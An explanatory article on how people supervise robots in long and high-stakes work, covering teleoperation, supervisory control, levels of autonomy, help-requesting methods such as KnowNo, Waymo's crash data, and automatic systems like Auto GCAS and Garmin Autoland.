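# Human supervision of robots in long and high-stakes operations

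## What it means to supervise a robot

Human supervision of robots covers every arrangement in which a person directs, watches or stands ready to correct a machine that acts in the physical world. Robots differ in how much they depend on that person. The Seattle police bomb squad has a new four-legged robot with a 360-degree camera and an arm that can grasp and carry objects, but it is of little use without an operator. Technicians control it from as far as a mile away to inspect suspicious devices and open doors, as KIRO 7 reported in *Seattle Police unveil new 4-legged robot for arson, bomb investigations* (2026). The driverless taxis of Waymo, a sister company of Google, drive themselves until they meet something their software cannot resolve. When traffic cones stand in an unusual pattern, for example, the software may send a worker in a distant office a question about which lane the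 cones close. The worker looks at the camera feeds and answers, but the car stays in control of the driving the whole time, according to Waymo in *Fleet response* (2024).

### From teleoperation to full autonomy

The bomb robot is an example of teleoperation, in which a person continuously controls a robot's movements from a distance. The operator often sees the scene only through sensors and screens, and has to pay attention to the robot for the entire task. *Telesystems*, Robin Murphy's (2019) slides to a robotics textbook, gives two reasons to use teleoperation. It can be a workaround for software that cannot interpret the robot's sensor data well enough, or the robot may be meant to let a person apply their skill in a place they cannot go. Better software removes the need for the workaround but has little effect on the second reason.

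In supervisory control, a person sets goals, watches, and steps in, while the robot carries out the movements itself. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, contributed most to the concept. In his 1992 definition, which Murphy adapts, one or more people intermittently instruct a computer and continually receive information from it, while the computer closes the control loop through its own sensors and motors. For a robot arm, closing the loop means measuring where the arm is, comparing that with where it should be, correcting the difference, and repeating this many times a second. The computer does this work, much of which a teleoperator would do by eye and hand.

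Sheridan's *Automation* lists six functions of a supervisor: planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing problems, intervening, and learning from experience. Intervening here means any act by which a person stops, corrects, resets or takes over from a robot. Mars rover engineers perform all six functions. They program a rover for a full day at a time, an arrangement that *Task-Level Authoring for Remote Robot Teleoperation* places at the opposite end of a range from direct control. They plan the drive, write the commands, read the data that comes back, work out why a wheel met resistance, change the plan, and write a better one the next day. Much of this supervision happens before the robot moves.

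A person and a robot can also divide the work within a single task. In traded control they take turns, while in shared control both contribute at once, typically with the person choosing the course and the robot handling quick reactions such as avoiding an obstacle. A Carnegie Mellon vehicle used some of each in 1995, when it drove from Pittsburgh to San Diego. A computer steered for all but about 50 of the roughly 2,900 miles, and people took over for stretches such as getting on and off the interstate. Murphy classes the trip as autonomous but not fully autonomous, which seems right because the car would not have arrived without someone to drive those stretches.

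Waymo uses remote assistance, in which a distant person answers a robot's questions or suggests a course without steering it. Waymo explains in *Advice, not control* (2026) that the workers do not continuously monitor the cars. They respond to requests from the driving software, which can reject their advice. The lack of continuous monitoring distinguishes this arrangement from supervisory control, and it means the car has to be the first to recognise that something is wrong.

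Full autonomy, in the strict sense, means that the robot does the whole task, including handling faults, with nobody watching or on call. Many people use the word more loosely. NASA defines autonomy as a system's ability to reach its goals without outside control, and Smith, Mott and Williams adopt this definition in *Robot, Take the Joystick*, a 2024 interview study of space robotics professionals. A Waymo car in ordinary traffic meets NASA's definition but not the strict one. In *Building Strong Semi-Autonomous Systems* (2015), the computer scientist Shlomo Zilberstein proposed the term "semi-autonomous" for machines in this middle ground, which can operate by themselves under some conditions but may need a person to reach their goal. He argued that many systems called autonomous, including robot vacuum cleaners, are semi-autonomous.

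### A scale of ten levels

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on robot arms for underwater work, contains the best-known scale for grading this range. The scale has ten levels. The table applies its widely cited later form to an imagined robot that could place a clip during gallbladder removal. In this operation, a surgeon uses small clips to close the duct that drains the gallbladder, then cuts the duct. Clipping or cutting the wrong duct can injure the patient for life.

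| Level | What the computer does | What the surgeon does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Finds the duct, chooses the spot, places the clip |
| 2 | Shows all the possible positions for the clip | Chooses one and places the clip |
| 3 | Narrows the positions to a few | Chooses among them and places the clip |
| 4 | Suggests a single position | Accepts or rejects it and places the clip |
| 5 | Places the clip once the surgeon approves | Approves or refuses |
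| 6 | Places the clip after a short delay unless the surgeon objects | Objects in time, or lets it happen |
| 7 | Places the clip, then reports | Checks the result |
| 8 | Places the clip and reports only on request | Has to ask |
| 9 | Places the clip and reports only if its program calls for a report | May hear nothing |
| 10 | Selects and carries out everything, with no regard to the surgeon | Has no part |

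On this scale, a human is "in the loop" at levels 1 to 5, where the robot cannot take a given action until a person commands or approves it. A human is "on the loop" when the robot acts by itself while a person watches and can stop or correct it. Level 6 is the clearest example. Level 7 counts only if the action can still be corrected, which depends on the kind of action as well as the level. For example, a surgeon who learns of a misplaced clip may be able to remove it, but would have to repair a misplaced cut.

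The scale has had many critics. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Ben Shneiderman (2020) objects that a single line from human control to automation implies that more of one means less of the other. He puts them on separate axes, so a device can score high on both. His example is the surgical robot, whose automation lets surgeons make more precise incisions in hard-to-reach places. He makes the same objection to the six levels that the Society of Automotive Engineers uses for cars. Surgery has its own six-level scale. Sheridan himself was uneasy about the scale's reception, remarking in 2000 that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected.

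Another remedy is to grade the parts of a task separately. Smith and colleagues list five jobs that designers must assign to the person or to the robot: observing the surroundings, generating possible actions, selecting one, carrying it out, and detecting critical events. A robot may be at level 1 for selecting an action and near level 10 for carrying it out. The ten levels are still a good way to describe one decision about one action, but a poor way to describe a whole robot. A single overall level usually leaves out who notices when things go wrong, which matters most for safety.

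### Safe states and faults

How quickly a person must respond depends on whether the robot can wait. A safe state is a condition, such as standing still, in which a robot can wait without doing harm. For example, when the Mars rover Curiosity detects certain irregularities, it enters a "safe mode" in which it keeps its battery charged, stays in contact with the control centre and waits for engineers to make a new plan. Zilberstein contrasts this with a dead end, a situation from which the robot can no longer reach its goal even with human help. A rover with a flat battery and no means of charging it has reached a dead end, although it endangers nobody.

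He calls a semi-autonomous system "strong" if it takes account of what people can do for it when planning and always stays in a safe state until they do it. The definition assumes that help will come eventually, but not necessarily promptly, because people need time to switch activities, and more time when they are tired. Researchers use "neglect time" to mean how long a request for help can go unanswered before the robot's performance drops below an acceptable level, which can be all day for a robot vacuum cleaner in a corner.

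In some tasks, a robot has no safe state in which to stop and wait. A surgical arm that halts halfway through cutting a blood vessel leaves the patient bleeding. If a bomb-disposal robot stops next to a device with a running timer, the device can still explode. Stopping to call for help is therefore risky in these tasks, and the help has to be fast as well as competent.

To call for help, a robot needs fault detection, the ability to notice that it or its task has gone wrong. Fault recovery means returning the robot and its task to a state from which work can continue. If the clip slips out of the gripper, detection means noticing that there is no clip on the duct, and recovery means retrieving the lost clip, loading another and finding the duct again. A robot can detect a fault without recovering from it. Curiosity's software, for example, detects many irregularities but leaves recovery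 to engineers on Earth. Missing a fault is worse, because the robot carries on with the next step.

A person, the robot's own control program, or a runtime monitor can detect failures. A runtime monitor is software that tracks a robot at work and raises an alarm when it detects signs that the task is failing. It can spare a human supervisor hours of watching a screen, but it can also make the supervisor less alert. People tend to accept a machine's output despite signs that it is wrong, which psychologists call automation bias, so a supervisor may trust the absence of an alarm even when the robot is visibly struggling.

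### Long operations and high-stakes operations

A long operation has many dependent steps or runs continuously for hours, and early errors affect later steps. In a high-stakes operation, one failure can kill or injure people or cause irreversible damage. Length and high stakes are different reasons for having a supervisor, though people often mention them together.

Small errors can accumulate in a long operation. A robot that assembles a cabinet may set one hinge two millimetres too low, and the door then fails to close twenty steps later. The usual measure of reliability in continuous operation is the mean time between failures, the average running time from one failure to the next. A warehouse robot that drops a box every few hours does little damage each time, but it cannot run all night unless a person or a program corrects its failures. One person can perhaps supervise many such robots,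 and need not respond to each failure immediately.

In a high-stakes operation, a single error cannot be undone. Cutting a duct takes a second or two, and a supervisor who arrives afterwards cannot prevent the harm. The supervisor therefore has to approve the act beforehand or have a hand on the controls during it. Work can be long or dangerous without being both. A three-hour operation on a patient is both, so a small early error can lead, many steps later, to an irreversible cut.

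Distance also makes supervision harder. One of the space professionals whom Smith and colleagues interviewed described a mission with a signal delay of an hour or more and operations lasting only a few minutes. Nobody on Earth can approve each movement of such a robot, however high the stakes, so people have to do the supervising when they plan the operations.

### How a learned policy moves a robot

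Engineers used to write out a robot's movements step by step, and in many factories they still do. Newer robots often run a learned policy, a neural network that turns sensor readings into movements. In a typical design, the network takes the current camera images, the positions of the joints and a written instruction such as "put the cup on the shelf", and computes a short series of target positions for the arm and gripper, covering perhaps a second. The motors carry out some or all of the series, the cameras take new images, and the cycle repeats. To train the network, people guide a robot through the task many times, and a program adjusts the network's internal numbers until its output resembles what the people did. The trained network contains no rule such as "if the cup is wet, grip harder" that an engineer could read and check. It also computes movements for images unlike anything in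 its training, and the basic design doesn't flag those movements as guesses. The guesses are sometimes sensible because the new scene resembles the training scenes in the ways that matter. Engineers can't easily tell in advance which similarities matter, so they mostly find out by testing the robot.

Field reports show how narrow a robot's training can be. The startup Physical Intelligence used 176 successful demonstrations, about eight hours of data, to teach a robot to turn a sock inside out, according to the newsletter Understanding AI (2026). Its robot succeeded 52% of the time across a set of similar household tasks. In a Chinese pharmaceutical warehouse that the newsletter's reporter visited in May 2026, the robot's maker had to retrain it for each new item on the shelves. An unfamiliar box matters little in a warehouse, but the same kind of software gives a supervisor little warning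 of which unfamiliar thing will make it fail.

### Who supervises what in late 2026

Bomb technicians steer their robots from a distance. First responders also remotely control the legged robot that the US Department of Homeland Security recently assessed in Texas, as Newsroom America reported in *DHS Tests Robot Dog and Wireless Networks to Extend First Responders' Reach* (2026). In most robotic surgery, a surgeon at a console directs the instruments throughout. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance workers on duty at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. Most factory arms repeat programmed motions without an operator, and technicians step in when a fault stops the line. At home, the supervisor is usually the owner, who frees a stuck robot vacuum or carries it up the stairs.

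## The case for keeping a person in charge

A person still controls or watches most robots in dangerous work, but that may only reflect the limits of today's software. An argument for keeping a person in charge has to apply to better robots too. Supporters make four main arguments, which rest on different premises and call for different amounts of supervision.

### Situations nobody foresaw

Engineers can prepare a robot for situations they have thought of, and training can prepare it for situations that resemble its examples. A robot that works long enough outside the laboratory will meet situations of neither kind. People can often reason about situations they have never seen, because they know a great deal about the world beyond the task. A person should therefore be reachable and have the authority to direct the robot.

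Zilberstein borrows an example from Sebastian Thrun, who led Google's early work on self-driving cars. A car can drive on when a plastic bag blows in front of it, but it must stop when a police officer signals. Surgeons make a similar argument about patients. In *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics*, Granados, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) expect AI that learns from data to struggle with emergencies, unusual cases and operations that nobody has performed before. Engineers can prepare for any case that someone has described, so examples alone don't prove that a person is needed. Stronger evidence is that even companies with years of experience keep running into situations they didn't expect.

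On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and Waymo's driverless taxis stalled at intersections with their hazard lights on, the Cyprus Mail reported. Waymo's software is designed to treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, and the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the software sometimes sends a remote worker a request for confirmation first, and so many cars sent requests at once that the answers came late. Waymo suspended the service until the next day.

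The blackout is a problem for the argument, because an event that confuses one robot may confuse the whole fleet, leaving too few people to help. Missy Cummings, who directs the Autonomy and Robotics Center at George Mason University and used to advise the US road safety regulator, concludes that there should be more human help. She argues that remote workers exist for the moments when the system does not respond as it should, so the government should require backup for them in a catastrophe. She and Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, also want companies to need further permits once their fleets pass a certain size. Waymo responded by sending its cars information about power cuts so that they hesitate less, which should help in the next blackout. Cummings's proposal would also help in an earthquake, but it would mean paying staff who have little to do on an ordinary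 day.

Adding a person can also make results worse. Granados and colleagues cite evidence that people working with AI do better on average than people alone, but significantly worse than the better of the two alone, with the worst results on decision-making tasks. They reply that surgery needs its own experiments, and that surgeons must learn to rely on a system only as far as its record justifies. The evidence is probably a weaker argument against keeping a person in charge than it looks, because experimenters have to set their tasks in advance, so their averages can include few situations that nobody foresaw. It does give supervisors a good reason not to intervene in routine work.

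### Acts that cannot be undone

A supervisor who watches and corrects is good enough when the robot's mistakes are reversible, but any check on an irreversible act has to come before it. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that operate computers and robots, notes that a robot may reasonably try a reversible action when slightly unsure, but the same doubt may be unacceptable before an irreversible one.

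One difficulty is that the mistake may happen before the irreversible step. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, describe robots that look competent at every step even though they misread the scene or the goal early on, with no visible effect until a later contact with an object. A surgeon who approves only the final cut may see that the blade and the angle are right but miss that the robot picked out the wrong duct ten minutes earlier. People may also approve too readily after a long run of good proposals, an effect of automation bias.

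Granados and colleagues propose that the AI offer the surgeon several options for the next step, each with its probability of a good outcome and a margin of error. The surgeon then selects one, changes it if necessary and carries it out. Comparing options takes more thought than approving a single proposal, although a surgeon in a hurry can still pick the first one listed.

The other reply is that a person can check the robot's limits instead of each action. Before the AquaBeam robot removes prostate tissue, for example, the surgeon defines the treatment's targets and boundaries. Russell Taylor of Johns Hopkins University, in a comment on *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics*, likewise calls for models of the individual patient that keep the robot's actions within protective boundaries. A boundary can stop a bad movement at any point in the operation,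 whatever caused it, but only while the model still matches the patient. Soft tissue shifts during surgery, which can make the model inaccurate.

### When stopping does harm

Robots are usually made to stop when they are confused. But in a task with no safe state, stopping does harm, and carrying on without understanding the problem may do harm too, so a person who can continue the task properly has to be ready to take over. Whether a stop is safe can also depend on the surroundings. One stationary taxi is a nuisance, but the stalled taxis in San Francisco added to the congestion on streets that the blackout had already overwhelmed. Koopman said that stalled taxis would have been a problem in an earthquake.

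The case for keeping a person in charge is weakest when that person must take over quickly. Zilberstein cites research showing that drivers approaching a bend don't slow down enough unless they scan across the curve some five to eight seconds beforehand. A person who gets control two seconds before the bend can't do this, and at that moment even a car that has trouble interpreting the road may drive better.

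Zilberstein proposes a "strong" system, whose planner should put avoiding dead ends first and finding the most efficient route to the goal second. It should include idle actions that give people time to respond and override human commands that lead to a dead end. This works for a car that can slow down early or pull over, but not for a surgical arm that is halfway through a blood vessel. The arm's supervisor has to be at the controls already and so cannot supervise anything else.

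### Deciding whether to go on

A robot works towards the goal someone gave it, but new facts can make that goal wrong even when the robot can still achieve it. For example, a robot could still remove a tumour after the surgeon finds that it has spread, but the operation may no longer be worth the risk to the patient. Nothing has malfunctioned, so a monitor that looks for faults would not raise an alarm. Somebody who understands what the operation was for has to decide whether to continue.

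Granados and colleagues think that AI will almost certainly outperform surgeons at predicting what will happen during an operation. They still want the surgeon to decide, partly because surgeons usually understand the circumstances of the operation best and partly because of liability. These positions are compatible because a forecast can show that one course gives a longer life and another a less painful one, but the choice between them depends on what the patient wants.

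The same paper acknowledges that leaving the decision to one person can be dangerous, because a surgeon who decides alone may ignore a colleague's warning, with catastrophic results. It proposes that AI show evidence to the whole team, so that a nurse or an assistant can speak up, while the surgeon keeps the final decision. Of the four arguments, this one requires the least supervision. The person who decides need not watch every movement, but somebody has to notice new facts and report them.

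### Commanding each act or answering a call

Supporters of human control disagree about how much of it they want. Some want a person to command each critical act, while others would let the robot work by itself and call for help when its uncertainty is high. Granados and colleagues would keep the surgeon in command of the main decisions of an operation but delegate narrow tasks such as suturing, stapling and steering the camera to robots under a surgeon's oversight. They also expect future robots to defer to the surgeon when uncertainty is high.

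The strict version suits irreversible acts and tasks without a safe state, because a call for help may come too late. It is expensive, since one person can command only a few robots. The looser version suits unforeseen situations and lets one person help many robots. But it depends on the robot's software detecting when it cannot handle a situation, and much recent research aims to improve this detection.

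### How a robot decides to ask

Later work often starts from KnowNo, a system that Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) presented in *Robots That Ask For Help*. In their example, someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. The robot then proceeds as follows:

1. A large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, writes four possible next steps. The program adds a fifth choice, "an option not listed here".
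2. The model gives each option a probability of being the right one.
3. The program discards every option whose probability is below a threshold.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot goes ahead with it. Otherwise a person chooses among the remaining options, or halts the robot if none of them is right.
5. The robot carries out the chosen step and resumes the task.

Suppose the threshold is 0.2, and the model gives the plastic bowl 0.5 and the metal bowl 0.4. Both exceed the threshold, so both options remain and the robot asks a person for help.

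The threshold is hard to set because language models often give high probabilities to wrong answers, so an option with a probability of 0.9 may be right much less than nine times in ten. KnowNo therefore uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that does not require the probabilities to be accurate. The researchers collect 400 example scenarios, label the right answer in each, and record the probability that the model gave it. For a target of 85%, they multiply 401 by 0.85 and round up to 341. The threshold is the highest probability that at least 341 of the 400 right answers reached. In a new scenario of the same kind, the right answer should then also meet the threshold at least 85% of the time. In practice, the researchers set the threshold slightly lower in case the examples happen to be unrepresentative. For a task with several steps, they record the lowest probability that the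 model gave a right answer at any step, so the target applies to the whole task.

With a worse language model, the robot has to ask for help more often to reach the same target success rate. When Ren and colleagues replaced their model with GPT-3.5 in the kitchen scenarios, the share of cases that needed help rose from 67% to 86%, while the share of correct plans stayed at 87%.

The robot is guaranteed to complete at least the target share of its tasks if new scenarios come from the same distribution as the examples, the language model receives an accurate description of the scene, the person answers correctly, and the robot can physically carry out the action it chooses. The last assumption sometimes failed in the kitchen tests, where the robot had the right plan in 87% of trials but completed the task in only 76%. In another test, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's tastes.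 It completed 74% of the tasks, close to the target of 75%, compared with 38% without help. But it asked for help at 58% of the steps and at least once in 92% of the trials.

The first assumption is the most troubling for high-stakes work. A situation that nobody foresaw is unlike the examples, so the guarantee does not hold in the cases where, according to the first argument for supervision, it matters most. The guarantee is also an average, so a target of 85% allows 15 failures in 100 tasks without identifying which tasks will fail. A hospital could demand 99.9%, but the method would need at least 999 labelled examples before it could rule out any option, and the robot would presumably ask about nearly everything.

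### Newer systems and their limits

Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, dropped the assumption that the robot can do whatever it chooses. Their robot generates ten possible movements, a learned simulator predicts the result of each, and a model that handles images and text describes the results in words. The program then uses a threshold like KnowNo's to narrow down a list made up of these descriptions and "none of the above". If several options remain, the robot asks what the user meant, for instance which hand is dominant when the instruction mentions the hole on the "dominant-hand side". If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to take the controls, and it later learns from the correction. Nobody had to keep watch in either of the two tasks tested. When the robot sorted a cup into one of two bins, people had to intervene for 6% of an average run, against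 10% when a person watched throughout and stepped in at will. The difference was smaller in a harder task, inserting a block into a hole, at 5% against 6%.

Other systems try to estimate uncertainty about the movements themselves. In *INSIGHT*, Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025) trained a small network to predict, from the probabilities behind each short series of movements, whether the robot needed help. When people had labelled every step of the training data, the network first triggered a request for help at about the sixth step of a failing run, on average, but it also triggered 0.7 needless requests per successful run. When it was trained only on whether each run had succeeded, needless requests fell to 0.1, but the first request in a failing run came about two steps later. That delay may make little difference in the toy kitchen where these tests took place, but in surgery the robot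 could already have made the cut.

The most recent of these systems sets its threshold for requesting help by counting failed tasks. Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, trained a network to estimate how far the robot's next movement would differ from an expert's. They then ran the robot on practice tasks with many different thresholds, kept those with so few failures that luck was an unlikely explanation, and chose the one that led to the fewest requests. In simulation, one of their robots asked for help at 49% of its decision points and raised its success rate from 63% to 72%. With the same number of requests at random moments, it reached only 65.5%, so the timing of the requests mattered. On the longest tasks, the robot asked at 66% of decision points and still failed more than half the time. The helper in these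 tests was another trained program, which may have caused some of the failures.

A more basic objection is that a robot's uncertainty may be unrelated to its errors. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) asked six models that handle images and text to identify the causes of failures that the researchers had deliberately produced in a simulator. The models' stated confidence did not predict whether they were right. The order of the possible answers also affected whether some models named a cause at all. In three of the six combinations of model and failure type tested for this effect, the models declined to name a cause in 78% to 100% of cases when "cannot be determined" was last in the list, but in only 0% to 6% when it was first.

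Supporters of the looser version can reply that the newer systems do not simply trust stated confidence. Liu and colleagues train a separate estimator, and *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, a study of learned robot policies, offers two corrections for the miscalibration it found. Still, Kim and colleagues judged in their survey that methods that use uncertainty to trigger human intervention were immature, and the success rates above support that judgement.

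Pathak and Krishna would base the decision to ask a person on the robot's measured accuracy and the costs of mistakes and questions. In their example, a correct repair costs 1 unit and a question costs 3. A wrong repair costs 10, plus 1 for the correct repair that must follow. The person's answer is right 80% of the time, useless 15% of the time and wrong 5% of the time. If the robot's own diagnosis is right with probability *p*, acting on it costs 11 − 10*p* on average, and asking first costs 6 − 1.5*p*. Asking is better when *p* is below about 0.59. A robot that is right 40% of the time should ask, at an expected cost of 5.4 instead of 7, while one that is right 80% of the time should act, at an expected cost of 3 instead of 4.8.

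The same formula gives a rough estimate for higher stakes. If the penalty for a wrong repair is 1,000 units instead of 10, the robot should ask unless it is right at least 94% of the time. Raising the penalty further hardly changes that threshold, because about 6% of the person's answers that name a cause name the wrong one, and a robot that makes fewer mistakes than that gains nothing by asking.

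## The case for letting robots work without a supervisor

Opponents of compulsory supervision argue that a robot gains only as much from asking a person for help as the person knows, and that people are sometimes wrong. They add that a person may be too slow, out of contact, or impossible to find. They object to requiring someone to approve or watch a robot's work even where this makes the results worse, but few of them want to remove people altogether.

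### Comparing whole systems

Opponents of compulsory supervision argue that the injuries robots cause should be weighed against those people would have caused doing the same work. If robots cause 10 deaths where human operators would have caused 50, using them saves 40 lives, even if an attentive operator would have prevented all 10. Waymo cites a RAND Corporation study that applied this reasoning to the release of driverless cars. In its model, releasing cars that were only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for them to become much safer.

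Driverless taxis offer the largest test. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta. According to Waymo, they had 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 82% fewer crashes involving any injury. That is about 3 serious crashes instead of 58, and about 180 injury crashes instead of just over 1,000. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) gave the same percentages in November.

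Waymo computed these figures itself. The crashes come from reports that operators must file with the federal road safety regulator, and the mileage comes from the company. For the human benchmark, its researchers divided police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same counties by the miles people drove there, leaving out freeways. They gave more weight to the districts where Waymo's cars drive most, since crash rates are generally higher in dense areas. They also raised the human injury rate, because about 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without this correction, the 82% would be about 74%.

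The comparison omits freeways, does not adjust for time of day, and gives no separate death rate. Waymo says its cars have not driven far enough to calculate a meaningful one. A crash counts as serious only if a police report confirms it, and Waymo sometimes publishes before it has the report. There are so few serious crashes that three more would lower the 95% figure to 90%.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, provides an outside check. Its study *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024. The federal reports include scrapes that few drivers would mention to the police, so the researchers read each description and kept only the crashes they judged a reasonable person would have reported, which left 64 driverless Waymo crashes. Based on those crashes, Waymo's crash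 rate was 68% below the human rate, and its injury crash rate was 81% below.

The agreement on injuries is impressive because the two studies used such different inputs. The human rate was 3.77 injury crashes per million miles in Waymo's comparison but 1.49 in the IIHS study, which did not correct for unreported crashes or give extra weight to busy districts. The IIHS researchers also left out minor incidents on Waymo's side, so the two percentages were almost equal. However, both studies rely on Waymo's mileage, and no other company publishes enough data for the same calculation. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage by comparing the mix of crash types instead of crash rates. Its results also suggest that the cars are safer, but they cannot show by how much.

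Some of the reduction in injuries has little to do with good driving. Nobody was inside the car in 31 of the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues kept in their analysis, so there were fewer people to hurt. Waymo replies that crashes in which an airbag inflated, which do not depend on passengers, also fell by 82%. Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) argue that the comparison mostly demonstrates the value of automatic emergency braking, because the human benchmark includes old cars and distracted drivers. Insurance claims partly answer this objection. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars in general and 90% fewer than the newest human-driven cars, though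 the benchmark still includes distracted drivers. As Teoh and colleagues point out, a car can beat the average driver without being "safe", or as good as a person can be.

Waymo's safety record is strong evidence for choosing its software over a human driver, but weaker evidence against keeping the software and adding a supervisor in the front seat. Supervisors have weaknesses of their own, and Waymo does not publish the mileage of its cars with test drivers aboard, so outsiders can't work out whether those cars crash more or less often than the driverless ones.

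### Faster than a person can react

Some decisions must be made faster than a person can make them. Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented or have passed out during a hard manoeuvre. Such crashes accounted for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Air Force Magazine. Engineers had fitted the F-16 with six different warning systems, but the accident rate per flight hour had not changed. Unconscious pilots could not respond to the warnings, and conscious pilots were warned too early so often that they ignored the systems or switched them off.

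The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, which the US Air Force began fitting to F-16s in 2014, can steer an aircraft away from the ground without the pilot's help. Before takeoff, the pilot loads a digital map of the terrain. In flight, the computer locates the aircraft on the map, draws a profile of the highest ground ahead, and keeps recalculating the path the aircraft would follow if it pulled up at that moment. The computer takes over only when that path is about to touch the profile. It then rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity, and returns control to the pilot.

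The hard part was deciding how long the computer should wait before taking control. In test flights, pilots dived towards the ground at many angles and pulled out when they no longer felt comfortable. They did not want to get closer than about 1.5 seconds from impact. The designers set the computer to act later than that, with only 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of reaction time left, which is too little for a pilot to recover unaided. A pilot who knows where the ground is will therefore normally have pulled up already. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) lists the design rules in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid the collision. It makes sense to put avoiding the collision last, because pilots will switch off a system that keeps interrupting them.

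Pilots were reluctant to give up control, and the test team at first let them override the computer at any time. Testing then showed that the slightest override in the wrong direction could take the aircraft below its minimum altitude, according to NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre. In Plane & Pilot's *Future Flight*, Mark Skoog, a NASA engineer on the project, recalled fighter pilots reasoning that if they had only a split second left, they had obviously misunderstood the situation. They told him, "Take me out of the loop." The version in service still has an override, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, and pilots can switch the system off.

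The head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division said in NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) that the F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance system had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 aircraft by December 2026. Lockheed Martin helped develop the system and sells it, so the company has an interest in a high count, but an earlier count by the US Air Force's research laboratory was 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. One of the 13 pilots was a student in Arizona who lost consciousness during a high-speed manoeuvre, when no supervisor on the ground could have helped, and came round as the aircraft was already recovering.

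### When nobody can answer in time

A supervisor also needs a working link to the robot. A radio signal takes about 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon, so a controller on Earth who reacts instantly is still 2.6 seconds late. A lander descending at 30 metres a second falls nearly 80 metres in that time. The Moon lander Odysseus therefore had to find its own landing site and control its own touchdown, as the robotics engineer Wyatt Newman explained in an article for ETF Trends. Staff in Houston monitored its progress and adjusted its orbit beforehand. The need for autonomy did not make it reliable, and Odysseus tipped onto its side after reaching the surface in February 2024.

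Engineers can supervise a robot despite a communication delay if it can wait safely for their reply, as the Curiosity rover can by standing still on Mars. A poor link is a reason to let a robot work without a supervisor only when the robot cannot safely wait, as with a lander in mid-descent. Even then, people can do a good deal before the critical minutes begin, and Newman in fact presents the Odysseus lunar lander as an example of supervisory control.

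On Earth, hills and tunnels can block the link between a robot and its supervisor, and an enemy can jam it. Even when the link works, too many requests at once can leave robots waiting for answers, as Waymo found in the San Francisco blackout. A designer who expects such failures has to give the robot something sensible to do without an answer, even if that is only to stop.

### Too few skilled people

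If every robot needs a skilled supervisor, the number of skilled people limits how many robots can work, and some people get no service at all. If a robot causes serious complications in 4% of operations and a good surgeon does in 2%, a patient who can reach the surgeon should choose the surgeon. But a patient who has no surgeon within reach, and a 20% chance of dying if untreated, is probably better off with the robot. A rule that requires a surgeon at the robot's side would protect patients who can reach a surgeon, but it would harm those who can't by leaving them untreated.

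No hospital offers that choice today. The nearest working example is in small aircraft, which often carry a single pilot. If the pilot collapses, there may be nobody else on board who can fly, and nobody can come aboard to help. Autoland, a system from the avionics company Garmin, takes over when a pilot stops interacting with the aircraft. It chooses an airport, radios the control tower and lands. According to SlashGear's *First Emergency 'Autoland'*, it was first used in a real emergency in December 2025, when it safely landed a Beechcraft Super King Air that had lost cabin pressure near Denver. The landing is good evidence that the system works, but it was supervised. Two pilots were on board, and the aircraft's owner said they had been ready to take back control if anything went wrong.

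A shortage of people can also be a reason to have each person supervise several robots. Waymo has 70 remote workers for 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. Newman describes parcel-handling robots that can't perform perfectly but have made a billion picks with occasional help from remote staff. Both arrangements work because a car or a parcel can usually wait for help, but a surgical robot often can't. The shortage is therefore hardest to relieve in surgery, where a poor robot would also do the most damage.

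### How far the cases carry over

The four cases have a good deal in common, and much of it is missing from the work that people worry about most.

| Case | How limited was the task? | Were the likely failures known? | Who was still there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's taxis | Mapped city streets, almost no snow | Common crash types, yes; rare events, only partly | Remote staff, on request |
| Auto GCAS | One hazard, one manoeuvre | Yes, from decades of crashes and test flights | The pilot, who flies the rest of the mission |
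| Odysseus | One planned descent | Partly, since few landings had come before it | Houston staff, until the final descent |
| Autoland | One flight to a runway | Largely, for the landing itself | Two pilots in the cockpit |

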